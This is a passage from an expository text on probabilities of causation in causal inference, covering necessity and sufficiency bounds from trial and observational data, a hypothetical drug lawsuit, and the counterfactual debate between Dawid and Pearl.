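Even without confounding, PN and PS depend on the mechanism. The alternative lamp equations from the previous section give the same probabilities of light, but under them every lamp that is lit with the switch on would be dark with it off. PN is therefore 1, and PS is 0.82/0.90, or about 0.91.

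Changes in the mechanism also affect PN and PS differently. Pearl proves that an independent obstacle to the effect leaves PN unchanged, while an independent alternative cause leaves PS unchanged. If the lamp's bulb works with probability 0.9, PS drops from 0.8 to about 0.71, but PN stays at 0.88, because the bulb must be working if the lamp is lit. Suppose instead that the bulb always works and a battery lights the lamp half the time, whatever the switch does. PN then drops to about 0.40, but PS stays at 0.8, because the battery can't be working if the lamp is dark.

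Like other probabilities under determinism, PN depends on what we know about the case. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan to Alice, who has bad credit. Among all the women the lender refuses, the probability that being a woman was necessary for the refusal is 0.43. Among women with bad credit it is 0.045, because the lender would have refused nearly all of them even if they had been men. PS, by contrast, rises from 0.83 to 1.

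### The match and the oxygen

Someone strikes a match in a room and starts a fire. The fire would not have started without the match, but it would not have started without oxygen either. The probability of necessity (PN) is 1 for both, yet most people would say the match caused the fire and not mention the oxygen.

The match and the oxygen differ in PS. If nobody had struck a match, striking one would have started a fire provided there was oxygen, so the match's PS is the probability of oxygen, perhaps 0.999. If there had been no oxygen, adding it would have started a fire only if someone was striking a match, so the oxygen's PS is the probability of that, perhaps 0.001. (Both figures assume that the presence of oxygen and the striking of a match are independent.) The same reasoning gives the right answer when the usual conditions are reversed. In a factory that keeps oxygen out of a chamber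 full of sparks, oxygen has the higher PS, and an investigator would blame the leak that let it in.

Tian and Pearl note that the oxygen would rank above the match on necessity alone. If a stray spark might have started the fire without the match, the match's PN is below 1, but the oxygen's is still 1.

Sufficiency alone doesn't work either. Suppose a gunman shoots and kills someone from 1,000 metres away. Such shots rarely hit, so PS is very low, but the gunman is obviously responsible for the death. Tian and Pearl conclude that a good explanation must balance necessity and sufficiency, though they give no rule for doing so.

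PS can differ from the probability of a fire after someone strikes a match. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) imagines that a fair coin determines whether there is oxygen, and that someone strikes a match exactly when there is oxygen. If we intervened to strike a match every time, there would be a fire half the time. But PS is 0, because there is no oxygen whenever nobody strikes a match, so striking one would not have started a fire.

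Pearl also considers two independent coins, one for the oxygen and one for the match, and gets a PS of 1/3 for each. This seems to be a slip. He updates only on the absence of fire, but his definition of the match's PS also assumes that nobody struck a match. Given that assumption, the absence of fire provides no further information about the oxygen, so PS is 1/2.

### When the route to the effect matters

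PN and PS depend only on whether the effect would occur with and without the cause, not on how it comes about. Pearl illustrates the problem with a light bulb and two switches. Either switch can light the bulb, but turning on the first also disconnects the second. When both are on, we would say the first switch is lighting the bulb. Yet both switches have a PS of 1, and both have a PN of 0 because the bulb would stay lit if we turned off either one alone.

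Lawyers could face a similar problem. In a story from Patrick Suppes, one enemy puts cyanide in a desert traveller's water, and another, who doesn't know about the poison, shoots a hole in the canteen. The traveller dies. Either act would have been enough to kill him, so neither was necessary. A post-mortem might still settle who killed him. If it finds cyanide, he must have drunk the water before the canteen emptied, so the shot did not kill him.

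Such findings are hard to include in PS. Suppose a rifleman's shots are fatal 99% of the time, and a prisoner might also die of fright. The prisoner dies after a shot, and a doctor finds the bullet in his leg, so fright evidently killed him. PS is about a case where the rifleman has not fired, so adding this finding to its conditions gives us a living prisoner who already has a bullet in his leg. Pearl instead adds the condition that the bullet would hit the leg if the rifleman fired, which reduces PS to 0. This requires a model that includes where the bullet lands.

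Timing raises another difficulty. As *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* points out, the four kinds of individual describe only whether people have the disease by the end of a study. Suppose a man would get lung cancer at 60 if he smoked and at 75 if he didn't. In a study that follows him until he is 80, he counts as always affected, so his smoking has a PN of 0 even though it made him get cancer fifteen years earlier.

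For cases with more than one sufficient cause, Pearl proposes testing for necessity in a slightly altered model. Suppose two switches are on and both are supplying current to a bulb. Turning off either switch alone would leave the bulb lit, but if we disconnect one from the power, turning off the other makes the bulb go dark. Pearl therefore counts each switch as an actual cause of the light. To decide which alterations are legitimate, we have to know how the circuit works inside, and a list of the switch positions that light the bulb doesn't include that information.

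## What data can establish about the probability of causation

Someone who can inspect a circuit can work out whether the switch was necessary for the light, but doctors and courts can rarely inspect the mechanism behind a death. They have records of how often people die with a drug and without it, and from these they can usually calculate only a range for the probability of necessity (PN).

Researchers can observe only one outcome for each person. If a patient takes a drug and dies, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Giving someone the drug one month and withholding it the next doesn't solve the problem, because the patient's body changes in the meantime, and nobody can repeat the test on a patient who has died. In *Estimating Individualized Causes of Effects by Leveraging Population Data*, Mueller (2021) calls this by its common name, the fundamental problem of causal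 inference.

### What a trial establishes

Let a be the share of people who would have the effect in any case, n the share who would never have it, h the share whom the cause harms, and q the share whom it protects. As the previous section explained, the rates in a large randomised trial give only two sums of these shares:

P(y | do(x)) = a + h

P(y | do(not x)) = a + q.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is h. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

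PNS = P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(not x)) + q.

Since q can't be negative, PNS is at least the difference between the two rates. It also can't be greater than a + h, the rate with the cause, or greater than n + h, the share of people who would escape the effect without the cause. Therefore

max[0, P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(not x))] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y | do(x)), P(not y | do(not x))].

Suppose someone knows only that the lamp lights with probability 0.82 when the switch is on and 0.10 when it is off. PNS is then at least 0.72 and at most 0.82, the smaller of 0.82 and 0.90. If there is no confounding, PN is PNS divided by 0.82, so it is between about 0.88 and 1. The two sets of lamp equations discussed earlier give the two ends of this range.

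This range is narrow because the switch has a large effect. In Joe's trial, where half the treated patients and half the untreated patients died, PNS could be anything from 0 to 0.5 and PN anything from 0 to 1.

Mueller's example of an imaginary epidemic falls between these extremes. In a trial, 57% of older people survive if vaccinated and 37% if not, compared with 55% and 45% of younger people. Here PNS is the share of people whom the vaccine would save. It lies between 20% and 57% for the older group and between 10% and 55% for the younger one, so the trial doesn't show which group has the higher PNS.

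### Adding observational data

Records of people who chose for themselves can narrow these ranges. In the formulas, p₁ stands for P(y | do(x)) and p₀ for P(y | do(not x)).

If nobody took the cause, a share p₀ of the population would have the effect. Some of these people avoid the cause anyway, and their share of the population, P(not x, y), can be calculated from the records. The remaining people, a share p₀ − P(not x, y) of the population, take the cause but would have had the effect without it.

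Now consider the people who took the cause and had the effect, a share P(x, y) of the population. At most p₀ − P(not x, y) of them would have had the effect anyway. The cause was therefore necessary for at least P(x, y) + P(not x, y) − p₀, which equals P(y) − p₀. Similar reasoning gives an upper limit, so

max[0, (P(y) − p₀) / P(x, y)] ≤ PN ≤ min[1, (1 − p₀ − P(not x, not y)) / P(x, y)].

Tian and Pearl obtained these limits by linear programming, a method for finding the largest and smallest values that a sum can take when its terms must satisfy certain linear equations. They divided each of the four kinds of individual into those who take the cause when left to choose and those who don't. This gives eight unknown shares, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. The observational data supply three more equations, and the trial supplies two. These six equations limit the shares but don't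 determine them. A computer program by Alexander Balke then found general formulas for the extreme values.

For PNS, the lower limit is the largest of four quantities:

0, p₁ − p₀, P(y) − p₀, p₁ − P(y).

The upper limit is the smallest of another four:

p₁, 1 − p₀, P(x, y) + P(not x, not y), p₁ − p₀ + P(x, not y) + P(not x, y).

Swapping the cause with its absence, and the effect with its absence, turns the limits for the probability of necessity (PN) into those for the probability of sufficiency (PS). All these limits are sharp, meaning that for every value between them, some causal model with that value fits both sets of data. No statistical technique can narrow the range further without another assumption or more information.

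Mueller reports that suitable observational data would narrow PNS to between 0.20 and 0.40 for the older group and between 0.40 and 0.55 for the younger one. The following figures would produce the younger group's range. Of every 100 younger people left to choose, 60 get vaccinated, of whom 50 survive. Of the 40 who don't get vaccinated, 35 survive. According to the trial, 45 of the 100 would survive if nobody were vaccinated. Those 45 include the 35 unvaccinated survivors, so only 10 of the vaccinated would have survived without the vaccine. Since 50 of them did survive, the vaccine saved at least 40.

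Mueller suggests that, given these ranges, a health service should offer the vaccine to younger people first instead of older people. This doesn't follow if the aim is to save as many lives as possible. The vaccine raises survival among the young by only 10 percentage points, so if it saves at least 40% of them, it must kill at least 30%. Vaccinating 100 older people would still save 20 lives on balance, compared with 10 for 100 younger people. The higher PNS would matter if doctors could find out in advance whom the vaccine would save and whom it would kill.

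### No confounding and no prevention

If there is no confounding, the observed rates P(y | x) and P(y | not x) are equal to p₁ and p₀, so either a trial or observational data will do. Let RR be the risk ratio, P(y | x) / P(y | not x). The limits on PN become

max[0, 1 − 1/RR] ≤ PN ≤ min[1, P(not y | not x) / P(y | x)].

The lamp's risk ratio is 8.2, which gives the lower limit of 0.88 found above. In the town where 150 in a thousand people would get lung cancer if everyone smoked and 10 would if no one did, the risk ratio is 15. If smokers there don't differ from other people in how they would respond to smoking, PN for a smoker with lung cancer is at least 0.93.

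If we instead assume that the cause never prevents the effect, q is 0 and PNS is exactly p₁ − p₀, which a trial can determine. The trial alone gives no information about PN, because PN concerns the people who actually take the cause, and they may differ from the people in the trial. With observational data as well, PN is exactly (P(y) − p₀) / P(x, y), which is the earlier lower limit. The "at most" in the derivation becomes "exactly" because, under this assumption, everyone who takes the cause and would have had the effect anyway does have the effect.

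Under both assumptions,

PN = 1 − 1/RR.

PN is above one half exactly when the risk ratio is above 2, which is why courts have often asked whether an exposure doubled the risk. Epidemiologists usually call 1 − 1/RR the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl object to the name because the formula contains only observed frequencies and gives the probability of causation only if both assumptions hold.

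If there is confounding but no prevention, the formula needs a correction:

PN = 1 − 1/RR + (P(y | not x) − p₀) / P(x, y).

The correction can be large when few people have both the exposure and the effect, because its denominator is their share of the population.

| Assumptions | Trial only | Observational data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding and no prevention | PN = 1 − 1/RR | PN = 1 − 1/RR | PN = 1 − 1/RR |
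| No confounding | A range for PN | A range for PN | A range for PN |
| No prevention | Nothing about PN | Nothing about PN | PN, from the corrected formula |
| Neither | Nothing about PN | Nothing about PN | A range for PN |

Researchers with both kinds of data can partly test these assumptions. If there is no confounding, the rates in the trial and in the observational data should agree. If there is no prevention, the overall rate P(y) must lie between p₀ and p₁. The data on younger people in the vaccine example fail this second test. When they choose for themselves, 85% survive, but only 55% would survive if everyone were vaccinated, so some who survive without the vaccine would die with it. Passing the test doesn't prove that there is no prevention, since P(y) can lie between p₀ and p₁ even if the cause prevents the outcome in some people.

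### The drug lawsuit

Tian and Pearl apply the limits to an imaginary lawsuit. Mr A took a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease, and died. The plaintiff sues the manufacturer, which cites a trial in which the drug raised the death rate only slightly. The plaintiff replies that the trial covers patients in general, whereas Mr A chose to take the drug and died, and produces records of patients who also chose for themselves whether to take it. The manufacturer objects that these records may be badly biased, because terminally ill patients might be especially keen to take the drug. The table gives deaths per 1,000 people.

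| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 16 | 14 |
| Patients who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

Someone who applied 1 − 1/RR to the trial alone would calculate (0.016 − 0.014) / 0.016 = 0.125 and conclude that the drug probably did not kill Mr A. In the records, half the patients chose to take the drug, and they died far less often than those who did not, so the records alone suggest that the drug protects people.

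Combining the two gives a very different answer. The overall death rate in the records is 30 in 2,000, or 0.015, and the share of all patients who took the drug and died is 2 in 2,000, or 0.001. The lower limit on PN is therefore

(0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1.

The drug was certainly necessary for Mr A's death, whether or not it ever saves anyone.

We can see why by counting people. According to the trial, 28 of every 2,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. In the records, 28 of the 1,000 patients who avoided the drug died. Those 28 account for all the expected deaths without the drug, so none of the 1,000 patients who took it would have died without it. The two users who died would therefore both have lived if they had avoided it. The manufacturer was right that the patients' choices biased the records, but wrong about the direction, because the terminally ill patients had all avoided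 the drug.

The corrected formula gives the same result. The risk ratio in the records is 2/28, so 1 − 1/RR is −13, which can't be a probability. Adding the correction, (0.028 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 14, gives 1.

The drug is still not very dangerous for other patients. For a patient who survived without taking it, the probability that it would have been fatal (PS) is between about 0.002 and 0.031.

The certainty about Mr A depends on the trial and the records describing the same population. Suppose that 15 of every 1,000 untreated patients in the trial had died instead of 14. The lower limit would then be (0.015 − 0.015) / 0.001 = 0 and the upper limit would still be 1, so PN could have any value. If 13 had died, the lower limit would be 2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the court would have to conclude that the trial and the records didn't describe the same population.

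An error this small could easily arise. If each group contained only 1,000 people, chance alone could add or remove a death. Trials may also exclude patients who are close to death. If this trial had excluded one in fifteen of those who would die without the drug, it would have found about 14 deaths per 1,000 instead of the true 15.

Tian and Pearl, who admit they made up the numbers, defend the assumption of a single population on the grounds that experiments would be useless if their results didn't apply to people outside them. That is true, but an error that hardly matters for other purposes can matter a great deal here. One more death per 1,000 in the control group would reduce the drug's estimated effect from two extra deaths per 1,000 to one, but it would reduce the lower limit on PN from 1 to 0.

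### Covariates and partial causal diagrams

Researchers can often narrow the range by dividing people into subgroups according to a covariate, such as age or a gene. The treatment must not affect the covariate, or it could change which subgroup a person is in. Researchers also need to know the treatment's effect within each subgroup, either from a trial or from observational data without confounding in that subgroup. They then calculate the limits for each subgroup and average them.

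Suppose that half the patients in Joe's trial carry a certain gene. Among carriers, 80% die with the treatment and 20% without it, and among non-carriers the figures are reversed. Overall, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients still die. PNS is between 0.6 and 0.8 for carriers and between 0 and 0.2 for non-carriers. Knowing these rates narrows the range of PNS for all patients together from 0–0.5 to 0.3–0.5. If nobody knows whether Joe carried the gene, his PN is at least 0.6. If he did carry it, his PN is at least 0.75.

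The average of the subgroups' ranges is never wider than the original range, but it can be the same width. Mueller shows that, without confounding within subgroups, the lower limit rises only if the treatment increases the risk in some subgroups and reduces it in others. A covariate that merely separates people for whom a drug is slightly harmful from those for whom it is very harmful leaves the lower limit unchanged.

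Earlier methods required either a complete causal diagram or data on all the covariates together. The method in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) requires knowing only that the covariates are not effects of the treatment. The rest of the diagram can be unknown, and data on different covariates can come from separate tables. Each table adds equations to the linear program.

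In tests of the method on sets of 1,000 randomly generated populations, one covariate reduced the average width of the range for PNS from 0.214 to 0.162. Six covariates, measured separately, reduced it from 0.397 to 0.317. Using only the best of the six for each population achieved most of that second reduction, bringing the average width to 0.325.

Xie and Li also use mediators, the variables through which the treatment affects the outcome. This requires stronger assumptions. The measured covariates must account for all the confounding. Also, among people with the same covariates and the same mediator value under a given treatment, the outcome under that treatment must not depend on which treatment they actually took or on what their mediator value would have been under the other treatment. In populations with one confounder and one mediator, using both reduced the average width of the bounds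 from 0.283 to 0.231, while using the confounder alone reduced it to 0.242.

The mediator assumptions also make the equations nonlinear, so a numerical search may stop at a local optimum instead of the global one. The reported range would then be too narrow, which is a more serious error than being too wide. Averages over random populations also don't show how much a real medical study would gain.

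### Outcomes with more than two values

A patient may be cured, unchanged or dead, and may have several treatments to choose from. Linear programming still works in principle, but the number of unknowns grows very quickly, reaching 100 billion with ten treatments and ten outcomes. Li and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*, therefore derived formulas that don't require linear programming.

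In an imaginary example, a cancer patient wants to know the probability that surgery would kill him, chemotherapy would do nothing and radiation would cure him. The probability is at most 0.099, even though 71% of surgery patients in a trial died, 61% of chemotherapy patients were unchanged and 63% of radiation patients recovered. This limit comes from 900 patients who chose their own treatment. Any of them with all three responses would have died after surgery, stayed the same after chemotherapy or recovered after radiation, and only 89 patients had one of these outcomes.

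Li and Pearl mistakenly conclude that the patient should not consider radiation. Radiation cured 63% of the patients who received it in the trial, while chemotherapy cured about 10% and surgery 2%. The low probability means only that few patients have this particular combination of responses.

Their formulas for such combinations were not always sharp. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) derives sharp ones without further assumptions about the mechanism, though the trial and observational data must still come from one population. Its example concerns customers who would buy a peach drink, ignore a melon drink and add a durian drink to their basket without buying it. The older formulas put the share of such customers between 0.428 and 0.588. The new ones put it between 0.509 and 0.588, which shows that these customers are a majority.

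Some outcomes have a natural order, such as no, medium and high income. "No prevention" then means that the treatment never lowers the outcome, but that assumption no longer gives a single value for the probability of necessity (PN). *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adds the assumption that the treatment raises the outcome by at most one level. It applies this to a job training programme, defining medium income as anything up to 2,650 dollars.

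Based on a trial and a matched observational sample, an estimated 39.7% of trainees would have had no income without the training programme, while 24.3% had none with it. If the programme never lowered income and raised it by at most one level, the other 15.4% all moved from no income to medium income. Since 17.3% of trainees had a medium income, the probability that one of them would otherwise have had no income is 15.4/17.3, or about 0.89. If the programme could raise income by more than one level, the probability could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.89. Without either assumption, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

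The range from 0.31 to 0.89 is more believable than the single value, because an unemployed person who found a steady job could easily go from nothing to more than 2,650 dollars, skipping the middle level. The matched observational sample also has a problem. Its numbers of trainees at the three income levels are exactly double those in the trial, which suggests that they are the same people. If so, they were randomly assigned to the programme, and the right comparison would be the trial's own control group, which would give about 0.64 instead of 0.89.

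With a continuous outcome such as birth weight, the range depends on how much the cause can change the outcome. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,642 birth records from Pennsylvania to estimate how probable it is that a non-smoking mother's baby who weighed at least 3,000 grams would have weighed less than 2,500 grams if she had smoked. Assuming no confounding after adjusting for factors such as the mother's age and education, the probability is between 0.063 and 0.143.

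If smoking never increases birth weight, the upper limit falls to 0.088 and the lower limit stays the same. The range doesn't shrink to a single value, because the assumption doesn't determine how much weight a particular baby would have lost. Chaoge and colleagues also tried assuming that babies who would be heavier than others if their mothers didn't smoke would also tend to be heavier than others if their mothers smoked. They modeled this dependence in a standard way, with a Gaussian copula, and got an upper limit of 0.097. This assumption is easier to accept than the first, and here it narrows the range almost as much. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, since the original upper limit of 0.143 has a standard deviation of 0.038.

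### Effects through a mediator

Even if researchers know that a treatment was necessary and sufficient for an outcome, they may want to know how it worked. *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation* (Kawakami and Tian, 2025) divides PNS, the proportion of people who would recover with the treatment but not without it, into a direct and an indirect part. The indirect part covers those of them who would still recover if the treatment were withheld but the mediator took the value that the treatment would have produced. The direct part covers the rest, so the two parts add up to PNS.

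They applied this to a trial with 899 unemployed people, some of whom attended workshops on looking for work while others received a booklet. The outcome was whether a person's depression score was below a threshold, and the mediator was confidence in looking for work. They estimated PNS at 23.8%, with a 95% interval from 19.0% to 29.3%. The indirect part was also 23.8% and the direct part was 0%, which would mean the workshops prevented depression only by making people more confident.

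Getting single values requires a form of the no-prevention assumption that also covers the imagined combinations of treatment and mediator. It also requires no confounding between the treatment and the outcome, or between the mediator and the outcome. Kawakami and Tian consider these requirements reasonable partly because the researchers assigned people to the workshops at random, but confidence was not randomly assigned. Someone who was depressed before the trial might well have had less confidence and a worse score at the end, and the analysis did not adjust for any earlier characteristics. The split into 0% and 23.8% is therefore much less secure than the total.

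Kawakami and Tian also caution that a direct part of zero doesn't mean the workshops had no direct effect on depression. An earlier analysis of the same trial found both direct and indirect effects. The workshops could have directly lowered many people's scores even if everyone they brought below the threshold would have got there through confidence alone. *Decomposition of Probabilities of Causation with Two Mediators* (2025) extends the method to treatments that work through two intermediate variables, such as confidence and the number of job applications someone sends.

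## Whether each individual case has a definite counterfactual answer

The limits on the probability of necessity (PN) come from dividing people into four kinds, according to whether they would have the effect with the cause and whether they would have it without. This assumes that both questions have a definite answer for each person. If a man took a drug and died, for example, there must be a fact about whether he would have died without it. Statisticians disagree about whether to assume that such facts exist.

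### The charge of fatalism

Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objects that nobody can check assumptions about outcomes that never happened, though the conclusions may depend on them. He calls it fatalistic to suppose that a patient already has one fixed response to treatment and another to no treatment before anyone decides whether to treat. Unlike in ordinary fatalism, the doctor's decision still matters, because it determines which of the two responses occurs.

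Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, illustrates the objection with a headache. Let Y₁ be how long the headache lasts if he takes aspirin, and Y₀ how long it lasts if he doesn't. He can observe either one but never both, so no measurement could give him Y₁ − Y₀. Two theories can therefore make the same predictions about everything observable and still differ about Y₁ − Y₀, as the two models of Joe's trial do. Dawid thinks that theories with the same observable consequences should lead to the same conclusions.

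One could remove the ambiguity by assuming that aspirin shortens every headache by the same amount. Dawid considers this assumption just as arbitrary and impossible to refute. A trial could refute it, however, by finding that headaches vary more in length with aspirin than without, though no trial could confirm it, because other patterns of individual responses would produce the same results.

Dawid instead compares what happens under different regimes. In one regime a doctor gives the patient aspirin, in another the doctor withholds it, and in a third the patient decides. A causal hypothesis might be that headaches last equally long after aspirin whether the patient chose to take it or the doctor gave it. Researchers can test this by comparing frequencies, without having to say how long a particular headache would otherwise have lasted. Such comparisons are enough to help someone decide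 whether to take an aspirin, but not to judge afterwards whether it worked.

### Testing a counterfactual on the next headache

In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, a comment on Dawid's article, Pearl (2000) accepts that a fixed pair of responses looks fatalistic if it depends only on who the patient is. He says it looks more natural if the hidden state u includes everything that might affect the response, before and after the treatment. The pair of responses then follows from Laplace's determinism.

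Pearl also argues that counterfactuals have testable content, as scientific laws do. If it takes 6 volts to drive 2 amps through a resistor, Ohm's law implies that 3 amps would have taken 9. Nobody can pass both currents through the resistor at once, but an engineer can change the current and measure again. Similarly, Pearl interprets the claim that aspirin cured someone's headache as a prediction that aspirin will help that person next time.

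Suppose headaches go away within half an hour 60% of the time with aspirin and 30% of the time without it. From a trial with these results, researchers can conclude only that PN is between 0.5 and 1 for people whose headache went away after they took aspirin. If each person always responds the same way, researchers can find the exact value by withholding aspirin from these people for their next headache. PN is the share whose headache then lasts more than half an hour.

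If half of them recover without aspirin, PN is 0.5. But if 30% recover, either their responses are stable and PN is 0.7, or each headache is independent of the last and the second provides no information about the first. The researchers can find out which by giving the same people aspirin for a third headache. All of them will recover if their responses are stable, but only 60% will if the headaches are independent.

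Pearl is therefore right that the assumption of stable responses is testable, at least for headaches. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, question whether individual responses are stable over time. If they aren't, the test can't show what the first aspirin did. The test also wouldn't help a court decide about a patient who has died.

Pearl also argues more generally that if a conclusion has no practical consequences, its dependence on untestable assumptions does no harm, and if it does have consequences, they provide a test. But some consequences provide no test. A verdict that a drug killed Joe would cost its manufacturer money, but nothing that happened afterwards would show whether the verdict was correct.

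Pearl's defence of counterfactuals as tools is more convincing. Mathematicians use negative numbers although nobody can observe a negative quantity of apples, and statisticians can likewise use unobservable individual responses to derive an average effect that they can check in a trial. Pearl points out that researchers derived many of the main results about causal inference this way, even if they could have done so without counterfactuals. This justifies using individual responses in a calculation, but it doesn't show that a conclusion about one person's response is true.

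### Chances instead of fixed responses

Determinism doesn't guarantee that every counterfactual question has a definite answer. Suppose a woman left a coin lying on a table and wonders whether it would have landed heads if she had flipped it. Each exact flip has a definite result, but a slightly faster spin can change that result, and "if she had flipped it" doesn't specify an exact flip. "If he had not taken the drug" can be just as vague, since the patient might have taken a different drug, or the same drug a day later.

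In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) points out that the world may be deterministic even if its properties don't divide neatly into variables that determine one another through stable equations. A model can therefore leave some outcomes undetermined without implying that the world is random.

In 1989 Robins and Greenland proposed a stochastic model that gives each person two risks instead of two fixed outcomes. In the example of the town, 150 of a thousand people would get lung cancer if they all smoked, and 10 would if none did. In a deterministic model where smoking never prevents cancer, 10 people would get it anyway, 140 would get it only if they smoked, and 850 would never get it. In the simplest stochastic model, each person has a risk of 0.15 if they smoke and 0.01 if they don't.

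The two models predict the same average cancer rates but differ on the 150 smokers who get cancer. In the deterministic model, smoking was necessary for 140 of these cancers and made no difference to the other 10, so PN is 0.93. In the stochastic model, nothing distinguishes the 150 smokers from one another, and there is no definite answer to whether any one of them would have avoided cancer by not smoking. If a smoker's outcome is independent of what that person's outcome would have been without smoking, each of the 150 had a 0.99 probability of avoiding cancer by not smoking. Without an extra assumption like this one, a stochastic model doesn't give any value for PN.

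Beckers supplies such an assumption as part of a general theory. In his models, an equation may list several possible values for a variable instead of one. Suppose that untreated patients always die and that treated patients may recover or die. One patient was not treated and died. A deterministic model must contain some hidden factor that settles whether treatment would have saved her. In Beckers's model, treatment might or might not have saved her. It is false that she would have recovered with treatment, and also false that she would have died with it. David Lewis also rejected the principle that one of these two "would" claims must be true.

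Beckers's models hold fixed what actually happened. If Alice flips a coin and it lands heads, it is true that the coin would have landed heads if she had flipped it, since she did. In a similar theory by the logician Fausto Barbero, the coin might have landed tails. Beckers replies that this confuses the flip Alice made with another she might make later.

When the actual facts don't settle an outcome, it keeps its ordinary probability. Let p be the probability of recovery with treatment and q the probability without it. If there are no hidden factors, the probability that a patient would recover with treatment and die without it is

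PNS = p(1 − q).

For Joe's trial, this gives 0.25, whereas deterministic models give only a range from 0 to 0.5. Beckers's models also keep the causal diagrams and interventions of Pearl's theory and include deterministic models as a special case. However, PNS is no longer necessarily the share of patients of a certain kind, since it may come from chances that are the same for everyone.

Beckers acknowledges that assuming there are no hidden factors is a very strong assumption. Suppose that half the patients in Joe's trial have a 0.9 risk of death with the treatment and 0.1 without it, and that these risks are reversed for the other half. Half the patients in both the treatment and control arms will still die. But a patient who died under treatment has a 0.9 probability of belonging to the first half. The probability that he would have lived without the treatment is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 +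 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, whereas it would be 0.5 if there were no hidden factors.

This calculation uses a formula from Tian and Pearl, who allow the outcome to be uncertain even when u is known. Replacing fixed responses with chances therefore doesn't make PN easier to estimate from a trial. It only changes what researchers would need to know about the hidden factors, from each person's two outcomes to their two risks.

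### How much detail should count?

A court that uses PN has to decide which facts about the plaintiff to include. The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark raised this problem in 1999, in a case study of swine flu vaccine and Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Tian and Pearl report them as arguing that epidemiological evidence may be unable to prove what caused one person's illness, because it can't account for everything specific to that person. Freedman and Stark imply that a court should consider the probability of causation among people who share the plaintiff's characteristics.

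The invented vaccine figures below show how much this can matter. If we assume that there is no confounding and that the vaccine never prevents the disorder, PN is 1 minus the inverse of the risk ratio.

| Group | Share of people | Cases per million with the vaccine | Cases per million without it | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recent infection | 90% | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Recent infection | 10% | 30 | 21 | 0.30 |
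| Everyone | 100% | 12 | 3 | 0.75 |

A plaintiff who had recently had an infection would win if the court used the figures for everyone, but lose if it used those for people like him. His lawyers might then find a gene that raises the probability again. If the world is deterministic and his case has a definite answer, refining the comparison group in this way can end only when PN is 0 or 1. The court would then know what it had set out to discover, but no study could provide that much detail.

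Tian and Pearl doubt that lawmakers intended anything so strict. They argue that because the legal standard is only "more probable than not", courts are meant to ignore features that lack data and use the most specific features for which there are reliable data. PN always takes account of two features, the exposure and the injury.

This answer is sensible, and it treats PN as a number that depends on the available information, just as the tenant treated the probability that the lamp would light. But it also means a verdict can depend on which studies somebody has paid for. A manufacturer that expects a study of infected people to help the plaintiffs has a reason not to fund one. Courts also have to judge when data are reliable enough, because a study of a very specific group may contain only a few cases.

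### When a doubled risk is enough

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a risk ratio above 2 as the criterion for legal responsibility. Without confounding, such a ratio puts PN above one half, but the plaintiff must also resemble the people in the study in relevant ways. In the table, the risk ratio is 4 overall but only about 1.4 for people with a recent infection.

An exposure can still be more likely than not to have caused a person's disease when the risk ratio is below 2. Suppose 15 of every 100 exposed workers develop a disease by the age of 80, compared with 10 of every 100 unexposed workers. The risk ratio is 1.5, and PN is at least 1/3. But if the exposure also prevents the disease in 5 of every 100 workers, it must cause 10 of the 15 cases, and PN is 2/3. With confounding, the ratio can be even more misleading, as in the case of Mr A, where the trial's ratio was about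 1.14 and PN was 1.

Greenland and Robins have another objection to the rule, which applies even if the exposure never protects anyone. The exposure may bring on disease early in many people who would have had it anyway, like the smoker who got lung cancer at 60 instead of 75. Suppose it does this to all 10 of the workers who would have developed the disease without it. Only 5 of the 15 cases are excess cases, so PN for having the disease by 80 is 1/3. But all 15 workers became ill earlier than they would have without the exposure, so if the court asks whether the exposure caused a worker to become ill when he did, PN is 1.

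Recording the age at which people become ill helps to reveal this, but it may not show how many were affected. If the 10 workers became ill an average of two years early, the exposure might have brought the disease forward by two years in all of them, or by ten years in two of them and not at all in the other eight. A court can reasonably award less for a disease that came two years early than for one that would never have occurred without the exposure. But it can't conclude from a risk ratio of 1.5 that the exposure probably did the plaintiff no harm.

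Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, discuss a much stricter interpretation of American malpractice law, under which a doctor is liable only if it could have been determined at the time of treatment that the patient would be harmed with the treatment and not without it. Both outcomes would have to be certain, so a court could apply this standard using only the risks with and without treatment, without comparing two outcomes for the same person. This interpretation is a poor guide to lawsuits that require causation only to be "more probable than not", where PN can exceed one half even though both risks are far from 0 and 1.

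### Whether to give a man the drug

Doctors, unlike courts, have to decide before anyone knows the outcome. Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that doctors should consider how an individual might respond, as well as how similar people respond on average. In their imaginary example, a trial finds that a drug raises survival from 21% to 49% among both men and women. A survey then finds that 70% of each sex take the drug when they can choose. Among men, the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

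When men choose for themselves, 70% survive, but only 49% would survive if all of them took the drug, so the drug must kill at least 21% of men. It must save at least 49%, because the trial shows that it saves 28 percentage points more than it kills. The limits from the previous section show that these figures are exact, and that the drug saves about 28% of women and kills none.

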